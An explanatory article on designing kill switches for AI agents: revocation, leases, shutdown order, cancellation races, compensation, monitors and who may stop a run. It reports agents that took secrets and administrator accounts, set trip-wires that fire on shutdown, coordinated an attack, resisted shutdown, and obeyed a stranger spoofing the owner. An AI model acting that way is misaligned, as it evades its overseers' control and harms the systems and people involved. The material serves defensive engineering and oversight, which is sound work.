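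Amazon's cloud checks a role's current permissions on each request, so an administrator can add a rule that rejects every session that began before a given time. The rule works quickly, but it blocks everyone who was using the role, so if ten agents share one role, all ten lose access. The NCSC therefore advises giving each agent its own identity, separate from those of human users, with only the permissions its task needs. JetStream Security sells a kill switch built on the same idea. According to Help Net Security's *JetStream Security enables on-demand shutdown of compromised AI agents*, the company says the switch revokes a single agent's permissions, leaves the others running and can reverse the change. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents* describes a Straiker product that can also remove an agent's access to particular tools or data.

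Older kinds of credential, such as API keys, can be easier to revoke. An API key is a long password for software, and many services use them. A stolen key is dangerous because it may have no expiry date, but the service normally has to look the key up in its own list, so deleting it from the list works almost at once. An operator who knows which kind of credential each service uses can estimate how long revoking access will take there, which could be anything from a few seconds to most of a day.

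Revoking a credential disables every copy of it, which is a great advantage over ending the agent's process. For example, if a credential has been posted on the agents' message board, cancelling it stops every agent that read it there from using it. Revocation fails if the agent has credentials that the operator doesn't know about, such as the secrets and the administrator account that OpenAI's agents obtained for themselves.

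The NCSC suggests a design that avoids part of this problem. A proxy, which is a relay server between the agent and the service, holds the credential and adds it to each request. The agent never has the credential, so it can't copy or share it. The operator can stop the agent at the proxy immediately, however long the credential remains valid.

### Permissions that run out unless someone renews them

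Expiry slows down a revocation, but designers can also use it as a stop. Suppose the payment system accepts only permissions that last five minutes, and a separate control service renews the agent's permission every four minutes unless someone has ordered a stop. To halt the payments, the employee tells the control service not to renew the permission. The permission also runs out if the control service crashes or the agent breaks its connection to it, so losing contact with the agent stops the payments too.

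Engineers call such a permission a lease. It works like the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. With a five-minute lease, the agent can make new payments for at most five minutes after the last renewal, plus any difference between the two systems' clocks. The lease's expiry does not stop payments the bank has already accepted.

A lease works only if the agent can't renew it on its own and the service the agent calls enforces the expiry time. The lease should also be renewed only while the monitor is running and has raised no alarm, or only during hours when someone is on duty. If a script renews it around the clock, a successful renewal shows only that the network is up.

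Short leases can also stop harmless agents. If the control service is down for more than five minutes, every agent that depends on it loses its permissions, perhaps halfway through a task. After a few such outages, staff will be tempted to lengthen the leases, but each added hour is an hour in which an agent can't be stopped this way. A short lease is probably worth the trouble for tasks such as payments, while an hour may be short enough for an agent that only summarises documents.

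The NCSC recommends that credentials have the shortest workable lifetime. IT Brew quotes Jim Sherlock of the cybersecurity company ProCircular, who also prefers time-limited credentials, so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". Ordinary expiring credentials help less than a lease if the harness can renew them automatically and indefinitely.

### Cutting off the network or ending the process

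Blocking an agent's network connections is fast and works whatever kind of credential the agent holds. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the operator has to make sure the block also covers open ones. Without a network, the agent can't send a payment order or start work on another machine. It can still damage whatever is on its own machine, and if the model runs there too, the agent can keep running indefinitely.

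A network block can also cut off the connection that responders need for the clean-up and the monitoring software that shows them what the agent is doing. The operator can avoid this by keeping a separate connection for administrators that the agent can't use.

The NCSC advises organisations to deny network access by default and allow only what the task requires. It ranks network restrictions on a four-level scale, from unrestricted access to no outside network, with the model hosted locally. At the most restrictive level, it is hard to lose control of an agent over the internet. But if the agent misbehaves, the operator has no outside connection to cut and has to stop the machine or the software on it.

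Most people would think of switching an agent off as ending its process, which is how Yue's OpenClaw finally stopped. The operating system can end a process in well under a second, whatever the model would have done next. The delay in her case was the time it took her to run to the computer, which she could have avoided with a remote control that worked independently of the agent.

Ending an agent's process often doesn't stop everything. Other programs the agent started may keep running, and the server may be set to restart anything that stops. CrowdStrike's control against restarting addresses the second problem, but only on the computers or groups of computers that the administrator chooses.

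A process stop can also halt other work, depending on how the company set up its machines. MuleSoft says that on most platforms the only option is to shut down the shared software in which the agent runs, which takes several minutes and forces every healthy agent in it offline. MuleSoft has an interest in describing its competitors that way, but the problem is real wherever many agents share one process. The NCSC also has a scale for isolation, from an agent that runs alongside other work with none to an agent with dedicated hardware. If each agent has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical one with others, the operator can stop that agent alone.

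The operator can also suspend a virtual machine and save the contents of its memory, including the conversation and any running programs. Ending the process usually destroys that evidence. A suspended machine does nothing, so it is safer than a loop waiting for its next step, although any copies of its credentials elsewhere still work.

### Cutting off the model or the hardware

An agent's harness sends its prompts to a serving endpoint, the network address at which a model answers. If the endpoint refuses the requests, the agent can't decide on any further actions. This stop can reach agents nobody can locate, because they all have to contact the same address. That makes it the natural choice for a company with thousands of agents and no complete list of them.

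The endpoint usually belongs to the model's developer, and the agent to someone else. A customer can stop all of its agents that use an access key by cancelling that key. The developer can block one customer or withdraw the model altogether, but withdrawing it would also halt many unrelated services. Neither can stop a copy of the model running on someone else's computer. An opinion article in Gulf News makes this point about any shutdown that a provider promises, and it applies especially to open-weight models. Some harnesses also switch to a second model when the first stops responding. This is useful during outages, but it keeps the agent running after the first model is cut off, unless the operator blocks the second model too.

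Programs that the agent has already started don't need the model and will keep running. A network block would stop them from reaching other systems. The NCSC advises that organisations should always be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, and that stopping the agent's process may not be enough. Emergency controls may also have to restrict the agent's network access and cut its communications with the infrastructure that runs the model. The NCSC also recommends running the agent and the model on separate systems where possible, which makes the link between them easier to cut. This advice, which Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* dates to 20 August 2026, is interim, and the NCSC is working on formal guidance to replace it.

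Switching off the hardware works whatever the software is doing, but it halts everything on the machine, loses anything in memory, and leaves other machines running. To stop a large model this way, the operator would have to know every machine it runs on. If a company rents both its model and its servers, the hardware is in someone else's building.

Some newer products use hardware more selectively. IT Brew lists Nvidia's Sentry, launched on 28 September 2026, as a hardware-level protection that aims to monitor agents and quarantine those that leave their boundaries. A control that runs outside a server's operating system should be harder to disable for an agent that has taken over that system, as OpenAI's agents did on some machines. Independent tests would have to show how well Sentry resists such an agent in practice.

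The employee in the invoice example could start with a less drastic step, blocking payments to the false account at the gateway. The block takes effect at the next call and doesn't affect honest suppliers. She could then pause the harness loop while she checks what else has changed, and revoke the agent's credentials if she finds signs of wider trouble. She should have her own login to the payment system so that she can still cancel the two queued payments after revoking the agent's access.

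## How does a stop reach everything the agent has started?

Like the subagents and the queued payments, retries and scheduled jobs can continue after the main agent has stopped. A tool call that failed a minute ago may be due for a retry, and the agent may have scheduled a job to run every Monday.

Stopping the main agent can even set off new work. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when it stops receiving a regular signal from the agent. OpenAI's agents set up similar trip-wires in July 2026. Somebody has to disable such a task before stopping the agent, and can do so only if a record shows that the task exists. The paper therefore proposes that the environment record everything an agent starts, delegates or schedules, along with the permissions involved, and that a shutdown controller use that record.

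### The order of a shutdown

A shutdown that reaches the whole run has five steps:

1. Forbid new starts. The control service refuses any request from this run to start a subagent, schedule a job or add to a queue. It switches off automatic restarts and retries, and disables any task that the stop itself would trigger.
2. Mark the run as ended, in a record that every tool can read and the agent can't change.
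3. Pass the stop down the tree of runs. The main agent's harness stops its own loop and passes the order to each subagent's harness, which does the same for any subagents below it.
4. Freeze or drain the queues. Freezing holds every item where it is. Draining lets the items already in the queue go through but accepts no more.
5. Confirm that nothing is left, by checking every process, queue and schedule against the record of what the run started.

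If step 3 came first, the main agent could undo it by treating a stopped subagent as a failure and starting another. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists a related problem, in which a stop arrives while the harness is waiting to retry a call and the harness treats the stop as a failure. If the harness responds to failures by retrying, the stop only delays the call.

The choice in step 4 depends on what is in the queue. Draining would suit payment confirmations to honest suppliers, but it would send the two payments to the false account, so those need to be frozen.

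Developers usually build harnesses from frameworks, which are libraries of ready-made code, and these don't provide the whole sequence. *Airlock* (2026) compares their built-in controls and finds that stopping work already under way is mostly cooperative, meaning the running code has to respond to the request. A2A, a protocol through which agents hand tasks to one another, has no command to cancel everything, so the operator has to list the tasks and cancel them one at a time, and "success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received a message continue after the operator cancels.

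A harness may also report a stop that hasn't happened. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* describes a test in which someone pressed Ctrl-C, the usual way to interrupt a program, during a 30-second command. The harness immediately reported that it had aborted the command, but in all three trials the command ran to the end and made its change.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used open-source frameworks for the same fault. The test programs contained no model, so only the framework's behaviour could vary. Each program cancelled a run while a tool was working, then checked whether the tool's action still took effect. In all six frameworks, at least one common kind of tool completed its action after the framework had confirmed the cancellation. In three of them, the action stopped cleanly if the tool used code that Python can interrupt, but went ahead if the tool ran on a separate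 thread. An operator therefore can't tell from the stop button whether the stop will work, because that depends on the tool's code.

Pauses have a similar weakness. Five of the six frameworks can pause a run until a person approves an action, but in all five the pause blocked only its own branch, and an action in a parallel branch went ahead. Khan then ran four live models on one framework, using three tasks likely to produce parallel actions. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an important action took effect while the run was supposedly waiting for a decision. On tasks from an independent benchmark, the models mostly made their changes one at a time, so the problem is probably much rarer in ordinary use. An employee who pauses the invoice agent to check one payment should still check what else the model requested in the same step.

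### Starting a subagent during the stop

Even in the right order, these steps leave a gap. Suppose the employee presses stop just as the main agent is starting the payment subagent:

1. The control service approves the main agent's request to start the payment subagent.
2. The employee presses stop. The control service forbids new starts and lists the run's subagents, but finds only the two that are already running.
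3. The server that hosts subagents acts on the approved request and starts the payment subagent.
4. The control service ends the main agent and the two subagents on its list.

The payment subagent is now running but isn't on any list. Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which message arrives first. A second list would probably include it, but by then it could have started another subagent.

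A generation number closes the gap by moving the check from the start of a subagent to each of its actions. The control service keeps one current number for the run, say 7. Every subagent, tool call, queued item and scheduled job carries the number that was current when it began. To stop the run, the control service raises the current number to 8. Each tool rejects any call whose number is lower than the current one. The late payment subagent carries a 7, so it can keep calling the model, but every tool will reject its calls.

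A simple "ended" mark would block the same calls, but the number becomes useful when the company restarts the run to deal with the other 39 suppliers. The new agents carry an 8 and can work normally, while anything left over from before still carries a 7 and can't act. The old number no longer works for the clean-up software either, so that software needs its own permission, which should cover only cancelling and undoing.

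For this to work, a tool must check the generation number and carry out the action as one indivisible operation. Otherwise the number can change after a call passes the check but before it takes effect. The agent must also be unable to raise its own number. A bank won't check its customers' generation numbers, so a gateway in front of the bank has to do it.

Khan built a gate called SoundGate on this principle. It identifies a cancelled run by name instead of by number and refuses anything the run submits later. It blocked the late actions in all six frameworks. When Khan repeated the 1,200 live runs with every action going through the gate, no action took effect during a pause. The gate added about a millisecond to each change. It can block only actions that go through it, and Khan, who designed it, also ran the tests.

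### Confirming that all the work has ended

Asking each subagent in turn whether it has finished isn't enough for step 5. Suppose the control service asks the updating subagent, which reports that it is idle. The payment subagent then sends the updating subagent a question, becomes idle, and reports this when the control service asks. Both answers were correct when given, but the updating subagent is now working again.

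Dijkstra and Scholten (1979) solved this problem for any work that begins on one machine and spreads as machines delegate parts of it to others. Their method relies on acknowledgements, which are short replies to messages:

- Each process counts the messages it has sent that are still waiting for an acknowledgement.
- A process that isn't taking part joins when it receives a message. The sender becomes its parent, and the process withholds its acknowledgement of that message.
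- While it is taking part, it acknowledges any further message at once.
- When it has finished its work and its own count is zero, it sends its parent the withheld acknowledgement and leaves. A new message can bring it back.
- When the process that began the work has finished and its count is zero, all the work has ended.

The table applies this to the main agent and its three subagents, here called the reader, the updater and the payer. It shows each agent's count after each event.

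| Event | Main agent | Reader | Updater | Payer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The main agent gives each subagent a task | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reader sends the updater an account number, which the updater acknowledges at once | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The reader finishes and acknowledges its task | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The updater finishes and acknowledges its task | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The payer asks the updater a question, and the updater rejoins with the payer as its parent | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
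| The updater answers, finishes and acknowledges the question | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The payer finishes and acknowledges its task | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The payer's question no longer causes a mistake, because the payer can't acknowledge its task until the updater has acknowledged the question. The main agent's count therefore stays at 1 until both have finished.

The harnesses should send the acknowledgements, because a model's report that it has finished may be wrong. The control service should keep the final count, because stopping the main agent would destroy any count it holds. If a subagent crashes, its acknowledgement never arrives and the count never reaches zero. This error is safe because the operator keeps looking, but another program then has to confirm that the subagent is dead and take over its count.

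The method misses any hand-off that nobody counts. It would not have worked in July on OpenAI's agents, which began separately and passed work to each other through an improvised message board. It also treats a queue as finished once the queue acknowledges an item, so the payment queue must not acknowledge a payment until it has sent or deleted that payment.

### Cancelling and terminating

Temporal is a workflow engine, a program that runs long business processes and records each completed step so that the process can continue after a crash. Temporal's *Cancellation and termination* describes two ways to stop a process. Cancellation sends a request to the workflow (the code that directs the process), and the workflow can then undo earlier steps and notify other systems. Developers have to write this clean-up code. Termination closes the workflow immediately, without any clean-up, and Temporal's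 *Cancellation* recommends it only if a workflow is stuck. Temporal records who asked for either kind of stop and why.

Neither cancellation nor termination necessarily stops a step that is already running. Cancellation reaches a running step only if the step sends heartbeats, regular signals that it is still working. Without them, the step runs to the end. When Khan tested two otherwise identical steps, the one with heartbeats stopped in time, while the one without them still took effect after the cancellation. With termination, according to a reply in the forum thread *What exactly happens when we do terminate and cancel a workflow?*, the server closes the workflow but doesn't notify the workers, the programs that carry out its steps. A workflow may therefore appear closed while its last payment step is still running.

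In Temporal, a subagent could run as a child workflow. When the parent closes, Temporal's *Parent Close Policy* determines whether the child carries on, receives a request to cancel, or ends at once, which is the default. Ending at once is good for an emergency but leaves the child's work half done. A request to cancel may never reach the child. According to Temporal's Java documentation, this can happen in one mode where the parent gets confirmation straight away, if the parent then exits too soon.

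The usual compromise is to request a stop first and force it after a time limit. Temporal has no single command for this, according to a reply in *Terminate workflow if cancelation failed*, so developers have to add the time limit themselves. Kubernetes, a system for running software on groups of servers, does it by default. According to its *Pod Lifecycle* page, when an operator deletes a pod (one or more programs that run together), Kubernetes sends the programs a request to stop, allows a 30-second grace period, and then kills any still running. Kubernetes can also keep helper programs, such as one that writes the log, running until the main program has ended.

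At the pace of the 11 July attack on Hugging Face, an agent could take two or three more actions during the 30-second grace period, so it should lose its tools when that period starts. Kubernetes may also replace the pod, because the software that keeps a set number of copies running stops counting one that is shutting down. The operator has to lower that number before stopping the pod.

An operator in a hurry can set the grace period to zero and force the deletion. Kubernetes then removes the pod from its records without waiting for confirmation that the programs have ended, so an empty list of pods doesn't show that step 5 is complete.

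### Which actions can anyone undo?

Stopping every process does not undo what the run has already done. The company can exactly undo a reversible action, such as changing a field in its own database. It can only offset a compensable action, such as a payment, with another action, such as a refund. It can neither undo nor offset an irreversible action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email, which nobody can unsend.

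Effects outside the company are usually the hardest to undo. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, explains that these effects often can't be literally undone because the agent doesn't own the system it changed. An action can move from one class to another within minutes. A queued payment is reversible until the payment system sends it. After that it is compensable at best, and once a fraudster has withdrawn the money, it may be irreversible. *POLAR* (2026) gives actions a graded reversibility score, which fits these changes better than a fixed label.

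*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* recommends that any rule allowing an agent to change something also specify the compensating action. Staff then don't have to invent one during an incident. If nobody can think of one when writing the rule, that is a good reason to require a person's approval for each use.

### Intent logs and idempotency keys

A stop can arrive in the middle of an action. If the harness logs a payment only after making it, a stop between the two leaves a payment with no record. An intent log avoids this:

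1. The harness writes down what it is about to do and waits until the entry is safely on disk.
2. It carries out the action.
3. It writes down the outcome.

After a stop, an action finished if its entry has an outcome, and never began if it has no entry. An entry without an outcome is difficult because the action may or may not have happened. If each of the three subagents makes one tool call at a time, there can be at most three such entries, which is few enough to check by hand.

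SoundGate uses the same technique, known in databases as a write-ahead log. It saves each decision to disk before replying, and after a crash it reads the log back before accepting new requests. Reading back about 1.7 million entries took 1.7 to 3.3 seconds in Khan's tests. If the gate crashes after saving its permission for a payment but before replying, it will later refuse the same payment as a duplicate, even though no money has moved. Wrongly refusing a payment is usually better than paying twice.

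An idempotency key is a label that makes a repeated request harmless. The harness sends the key with a payment order, and the bank stores the key with the result. If another order arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again, so the harness can safely repeat an order when the bank's reply gets lost.

Keys are also useful after an ordinary pause. Khan found that the framework LangGraph, in both its Python and JavaScript versions, reruns an interrupted step from the beginning, so any action the step took before the pause happens twice. Three other frameworks keep a record of completed work and don't repeat it.

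The key has to identify the intended payment, not the attempt. Khan points out that a new key for each attempt gives no protection, and that using one key for two different actions blocks the second. If the key for supplier 17 contains only the invoice number, the bank will treat the later, correct payment as a repeat of the fraudulent one and won't make it. Adding the account number solves that problem but also lets the agent pay one invoice into two accounts. The invoice number alone is probably safer, with a person issuing a new key for the corrected payment.

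### Sagas

Databases can group changes into a transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. A single transaction is impractical for a run that lasts an hour and involves a bank, because the company's database can't undo what the bank has done, and locking the supplier records for an hour would hold up everyone else.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed an alternative in 1987, called a saga. As *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) explains, a saga splits a long transaction into smaller ones, each with a compensating action. If the steps are T1, T2 and so on, and their compensating actions are C1, C2 and so on, a saga that fails after its third step runs in this order:

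T1, T2, T3, C3, C2, C1

The compensating actions run in reverse because later steps may depend on earlier ones. For email 17, T1 could be changing the supplier record, T2 queuing a payment and T3 saving the note in memory. The saga would then delete the note before it cancelled the payment. If the payment is due to leave in two minutes, it could leave before the saga cancels it. Freezing the queue first prevents this, and the saga can then run in its usual reverse order.

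Other people and agents can see and act on a saga's unfinished work. Between T1 and C1, a colleague in another department could look up supplier 17 and pay the false account, and the agent's saga has no compensating action for that payment. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* notes that undoing one agent's work may also require coordination with other agents acting at the same time. A compensating action can itself fail, so it needs an idempotency key in case it has to be repeated. The software that runs compensating actions must run outside the agent, or the kill switch will stop the clean-up too.

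### Systems that give agents an undo

*POLAR* summarises two of the recent systems that apply these ideas to agents. In SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025), a language model writes the compensating actions when it plans the work, and the system runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS (Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps a stack of completed actions that a separate undo agent can reverse, and uses a severity score to determine whether to keep or reverse each group.

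Relying on a model to plan the undo is risky if someone has deceived it. After reading email 17, a model may consider the false account correct and have no reason to restore the old one. A plan it writes before opening any emails is safer. *Robust Agent Compensation* instead pairs each tool operation with one that compensates for it.

Holding changes back until the end of a task reduces the need for compensation. *Agentic Transaction* (2026) defines a unit of agent work that takes effect only if it meets its conditions; otherwise, the system reverses or compensates for it. *Cordon* (2026), which stages an agent's changes in this way, reports that undoing them took a median of 4.17 milliseconds in 15 trials with scripted failures and no model. In tests with a model, token use (the amount of text the model processed) fell by 23.6 to 28.4 percent, and model calls fell from 162 to between 119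 and 127.

The millisecond figure is for restoring files in the agent's workspace. No software can reverse a completed bank transfer that quickly. A company can get a similar benefit by holding every payment in a queue for a few hours, since cancelling a queued payment is much easier than recovering a sent one.

There is still little evidence about undoing an agent's real effects on the outside world. *Always-On Agents* found that only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any kind of rollback. *Robust Agent Compensation* reports that one benchmark could not be used to study side effects because its tasks only read data. Nobody can yet say how often compensating actions succeed when an agent has moved real money.

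### Cleaning up after email 17

The employee should deal with the five effects in order of urgency. The table covers the case where she knows what they are and has her own login.

| Effect | Class | What to do first | What to do next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two queued payments | Reversible until sent | Freeze both | Cancel them, then check the queue itself |
| One sent payment | Compensable, if the bank can recover the money | Ask the bank to recall it | Record the result and report the fraud |
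| One changed supplier record | Reversible | Block payments to this supplier | Restore the old account from the record's history |
| One note in memory | Reversible | Prevent new runs from reading it | Save a copy as evidence, then delete it |

Before restoring the record, she should check that it still contains the false account, because a colleague may already have corrected it. She should also search the memory for summaries that repeat the note.

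Suppose the stop had arrived a few seconds earlier, after the harness sent the first payment order but before the bank replied. The intent log would contain an entry without an outcome. As Khan notes, no gate can help at that point, because the order has already left. Repeating the order with the same idempotency key is the usual remedy for a lost reply, and it would be right for any of the 39 honest suppliers. It would be a mistake here, because the repeat would pay the fraudster if the original order never reached the bank.

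The employee should instead look up the payment by its key, without sending anything new. If the bank has already paid, she asks for a recall. If it has accepted the order but not yet paid, she cancels the order. If the bank has no record of the order, the order may still be on its way, so she asks the bank to block payments to the false account. She shouldn't mark the payment as unsent until it is too late for the order to arrive.

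When the agent resumes work on the other suppliers, its prompt should include what happened to each interrupted action. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* recommends different messages for an action that did not run and one that did not finish. If the harness leaves this out, the model may send an interrupted payment again.

Cancelling a step can also cause errors in later steps that depend on it. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), the coordinating software keeps a cancelled subtask in its records and gives it a placeholder result, which lets the dependent steps proceed. If the cancelled subtask was the check on a supplier's bank details, the payment could go ahead unchecked unless someone also changes the payment step.

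## Who decides to stop an agent, how fast, and how is the stop tested?

How much the employee has to clean up depends on how many actions the agent takes before it stops. The time to stop has four parts:

- detection, from the first harmful action until a monitor or a person notices it
- decision, from then until someone orders the stop
- propagation, from the order until it reaches everything the run has started
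- completion, until the last tool call in progress has ended

If the agent takes r actions a minute, the number of actions it takes in that time is

N = r × (detection + decision + propagation + completion)

Suppose the main agent and its subagents together take 12 actions a minute. A monitor detects the fraud after 5 minutes, staff take 30 minutes to decide to stop the agents, and the order takes 1 minute to reach every process. If no tool call is in progress by then, the number of actions taken before everything stops is N = 12 × (5 + 30 + 1 + 0) = 432. Delivering the order instantly would prevent only 12 of those actions, while deciding in 5 minutes would prevent 300.

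Many of the 432 actions may be ordinary work on legitimate invoices, so N is an upper limit on the harmful ones. The formula also assumes a steady rate. If the agent keeps starting subagents and its rate doubles every 12 minutes, it will take about 1,450 actions in the same 36 minutes.

### Actions that need approval beforehand

At 12 actions a minute, the agent acts every five seconds. A stop can prevent the second harmful action only if its four parts take less than five seconds in total, and it can never prevent the first. So if a single action could do unacceptable harm, someone or something has to approve it before the harness carries it out. For the invoice agent, such actions include paying a newly changed bank account, deleting records that have no backup, creating a login, and widening its own permissions.

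For other actions, the designer can ask what would happen if the agent took 432 of them. Wrongly relabelling 432 invoices is a nuisance, but staff can undo it, whereas sending 432 emails to suppliers may need a rate limit or approval. A delay, such as holding every payment for a few hours, can replace approval if it lasts longer than it takes to stop the agent.

A person can't sensibly approve an action every five seconds. OpenAI's coding product Codex has an "auto-review" mode. Before a tool call that needs extra permissions runs, a second model checks it and, if it is risky, blocks it or asks the user. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the Hugging Face attack. The result may not hold for invoices, because a payment to a fraudster looks much more ordinary than an attack on a server.

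### Limits, monitors and people

A fixed limit is a rule in ordinary software, such as a cap of $20,000 in spending a day, 30 tool calls a minute, or five repeats of a failed call. The gateway can check such a limit before every call, so detection and decision are almost instant. However, a limit catches only what its designer foresaw. Three payments to one supplier would stay within all of these limits, but a rule against paying any account changed in the past week would catch them. The limit also has to block something, which Knight's $2 million limit did not.

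Limits are least effective when an agent's behavior changes gradually. In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes an assistant that drifts beyond its task one reasonable step at a time, so no single step justifies stopping it.

A monitoring model can look at the whole sequence. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity for every token (a word or part of a word) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger, more expensive systems, which examine the agent's tool calls and reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it monitors.

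In one experiment that Perez cites, a simple monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. At 12 actions a minute, that is about 18 seconds' warning, which is useful only if the stop is automatic. Monitors that read an agent's reasoning are also limited because a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research showing this, including work at Anthropic. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told Fortune that the company had designed its training to reduce this risk.

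People can notice problems that nobody planned for, such as a missing payment that a supplier phones about. But they are slow and often don't act. According to Perez, pilots break off only about 3 percent of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require it. He also describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where riders walked past a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. The man later died. The transit authority then ran a campaign about the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it suggests that telling people they may stop a machine can help them decide sooner.

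### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's agents complete a million runs, 10 of which are harmful. Its monitor catches 95 percent of harmful runs and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of harmless ones. The monitor will raise 9 or 10 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real. The table compares some improvements.

| Monitor | True alarms | False alarms | Share that are real |
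| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.01% | 9.5 | 100 | 8.7% |
| The monitor in the top row, then a check that keeps 95% of true alarms and 1% of false ones | 9 | 10 | 47% |

Perfect detection hardly helps, because nearly all the false alarms remain. Adding a second check helps most, so it makes sense to build a monitor in stages, as OpenAI does. The figures in the bottom row assume that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. If the same odd but innocent runs confuse both, the second check will remove fewer false alarms.

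The result also depends on how common harm is. About 700 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board joined the attack. The monitor in the top row would have flagged about 665 of them and probably at most one or two of the other agents. An alert from a risky evaluation therefore deserves a faster response than the same alert from routine office work.

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident gives no detection rate for its monitor. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, the company says only that new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions and that the actions they missed were all low severity.

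Staff who see many harmless alarms may misread a serious one. Perez notes that when alarms sounded at a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, operators blamed a familiar problem with condensate. The real cause was a toxic chemical, which killed four workers.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI changed what its responders should do when they are unsure. If the monitor finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Before this change, on 27 June, the on-call staff had let the run continue.

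The rule and OpenAI's 30-minute target for issuing the alert together allow an hour, enough time for about 320 actions at the pace of the 11 July attack. The true total would be higher, because the first half hour starts only when the monitor detects the activity, and the stop then takes time to spread.

The rule also depends on a low rate of false alarms. If the million runs in the example took place over a month, the monitor would raise about 34 alarms a day. At half an hour each, checking them would take 17 hours a day. A small team would have to pause a lot of harmless work or clear alarms without checking them carefully.

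OpenAI is developing tools to halt evaluations by type of workload, agent or task, so that responders don't have to find each run separately. It is also working on terminating evaluations automatically if the people it pages don't respond quickly. Railways have used the same principle for over a century. The Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rule book, which Perez consulted, required a driver who ran over a warning detonator to stop and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

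OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives fully autonomous shutdown for severe issues as the end goal. OpenAI also promises clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### Should stops be automatic?

Speed is the main argument for automatic stops. If software had ordered the stop as soon as it detected the fraud, the invoice agent would have taken 72 actions instead of 432. An automatic stop also avoids the human reluctance to abort that keeps pilots from breaking off a bad landing.

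The most obvious drawback is lost work. The monitor in the top row of the table would halt about 1,000 harmless runs to catch 9 or 10 harmful ones. OpenAI says it made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately conservative and has since adjusted them to reduce unnecessary interruptions (see the passage quoted in *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*).

People can also trigger a stop maliciously. Someone who learned which phrases set off the monitor could halt the invoice agent every morning with one email. Perez reports that a British train operator counted 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. He also describes an agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. An order to stop can require a login, but an automatic trigger has to react to text from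 anyone. It would be safer for the trigger to set aside the suspicious email and pause only the work based on it.

A switch that fires too often may also lead people to evade it. Staff could split a large payment to stay under a limit, raise the monitor's threshold, or run agents on unmonitored personal accounts. Operators may weaken the stop themselves. According to Perez, Washington's transit authority did not publicise its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranksters. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled by clothing caught in an escalator.

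Whether to stop an agent automatically depends on how much damage a missed alarm or a false one would do. With 1,000 false alarms for every 9.5 true ones, an automatic stop is worthwhile if it prevents more than about 105 times as much damage in a harmful run as it causes in a harmless one. Pausing an invoice run for ten minutes might cost $10, while fraud might cost $20,000, so an automatic pause makes sense. Killing a long run and losing a week's work is harder to justify on the same evidence. The best compromise is probably to pause runs automatically in doubtful cases and terminate them automatically for clear violations.

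### Steering instead of stopping

Some people would rather steer an agent than stop it, since a small correction can remove the harm and preserve the work. Regulators sometimes do something similar. In the 2023 American recall of two million Teslas that Perez describes, a software update added alerts and restrictions while every car stayed on the road. On current British trains, pulling the alarm at a platform applies the brakes, but between stations it alerts the driver, who can continue to the next platform so that passengers can get off safely.

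There is some evidence that instructions and a well-designed harness can greatly change an agent's behaviour. OpenAI found that agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used ChatGPT's harness and standing instructions. But OpenAI changed the set-up before the run, so the result doesn't show that a correction halfway through would work as well.

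Instructions can also backfire. In experiments Perez cites, most models were more likely to resist a shutdown when researchers put the instruction to allow it in the standing instructions instead of the user's message. The employee should steer the agent only if she knows how far the problem has spread and has no reason to suspect the agent is working against her.

People also need to know that a gentler response has begun. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm but noticed little or no response, and about thirteen climbed out onto the track. An agent's stop button should immediately show the employee that her order was received and what is happening in response.

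### Who may stop an agent, and who may restart it

Perez argues that stopping an agent involves law and organisation as well as engineering, and divides the problem into four questions. The table gives his answers for three kinds of system, with his term for each question in brackets.

| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What is it possible to stop? (technical affordances) | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in stages, because an abrupt stop is dangerous | Often only a part, while effects elsewhere continue |
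| Who may stop it? (interruption authority) | Anyone present | Qualified operators, regulators and courts | The developer, the deployer and the infrastructure operator, each for its own part |
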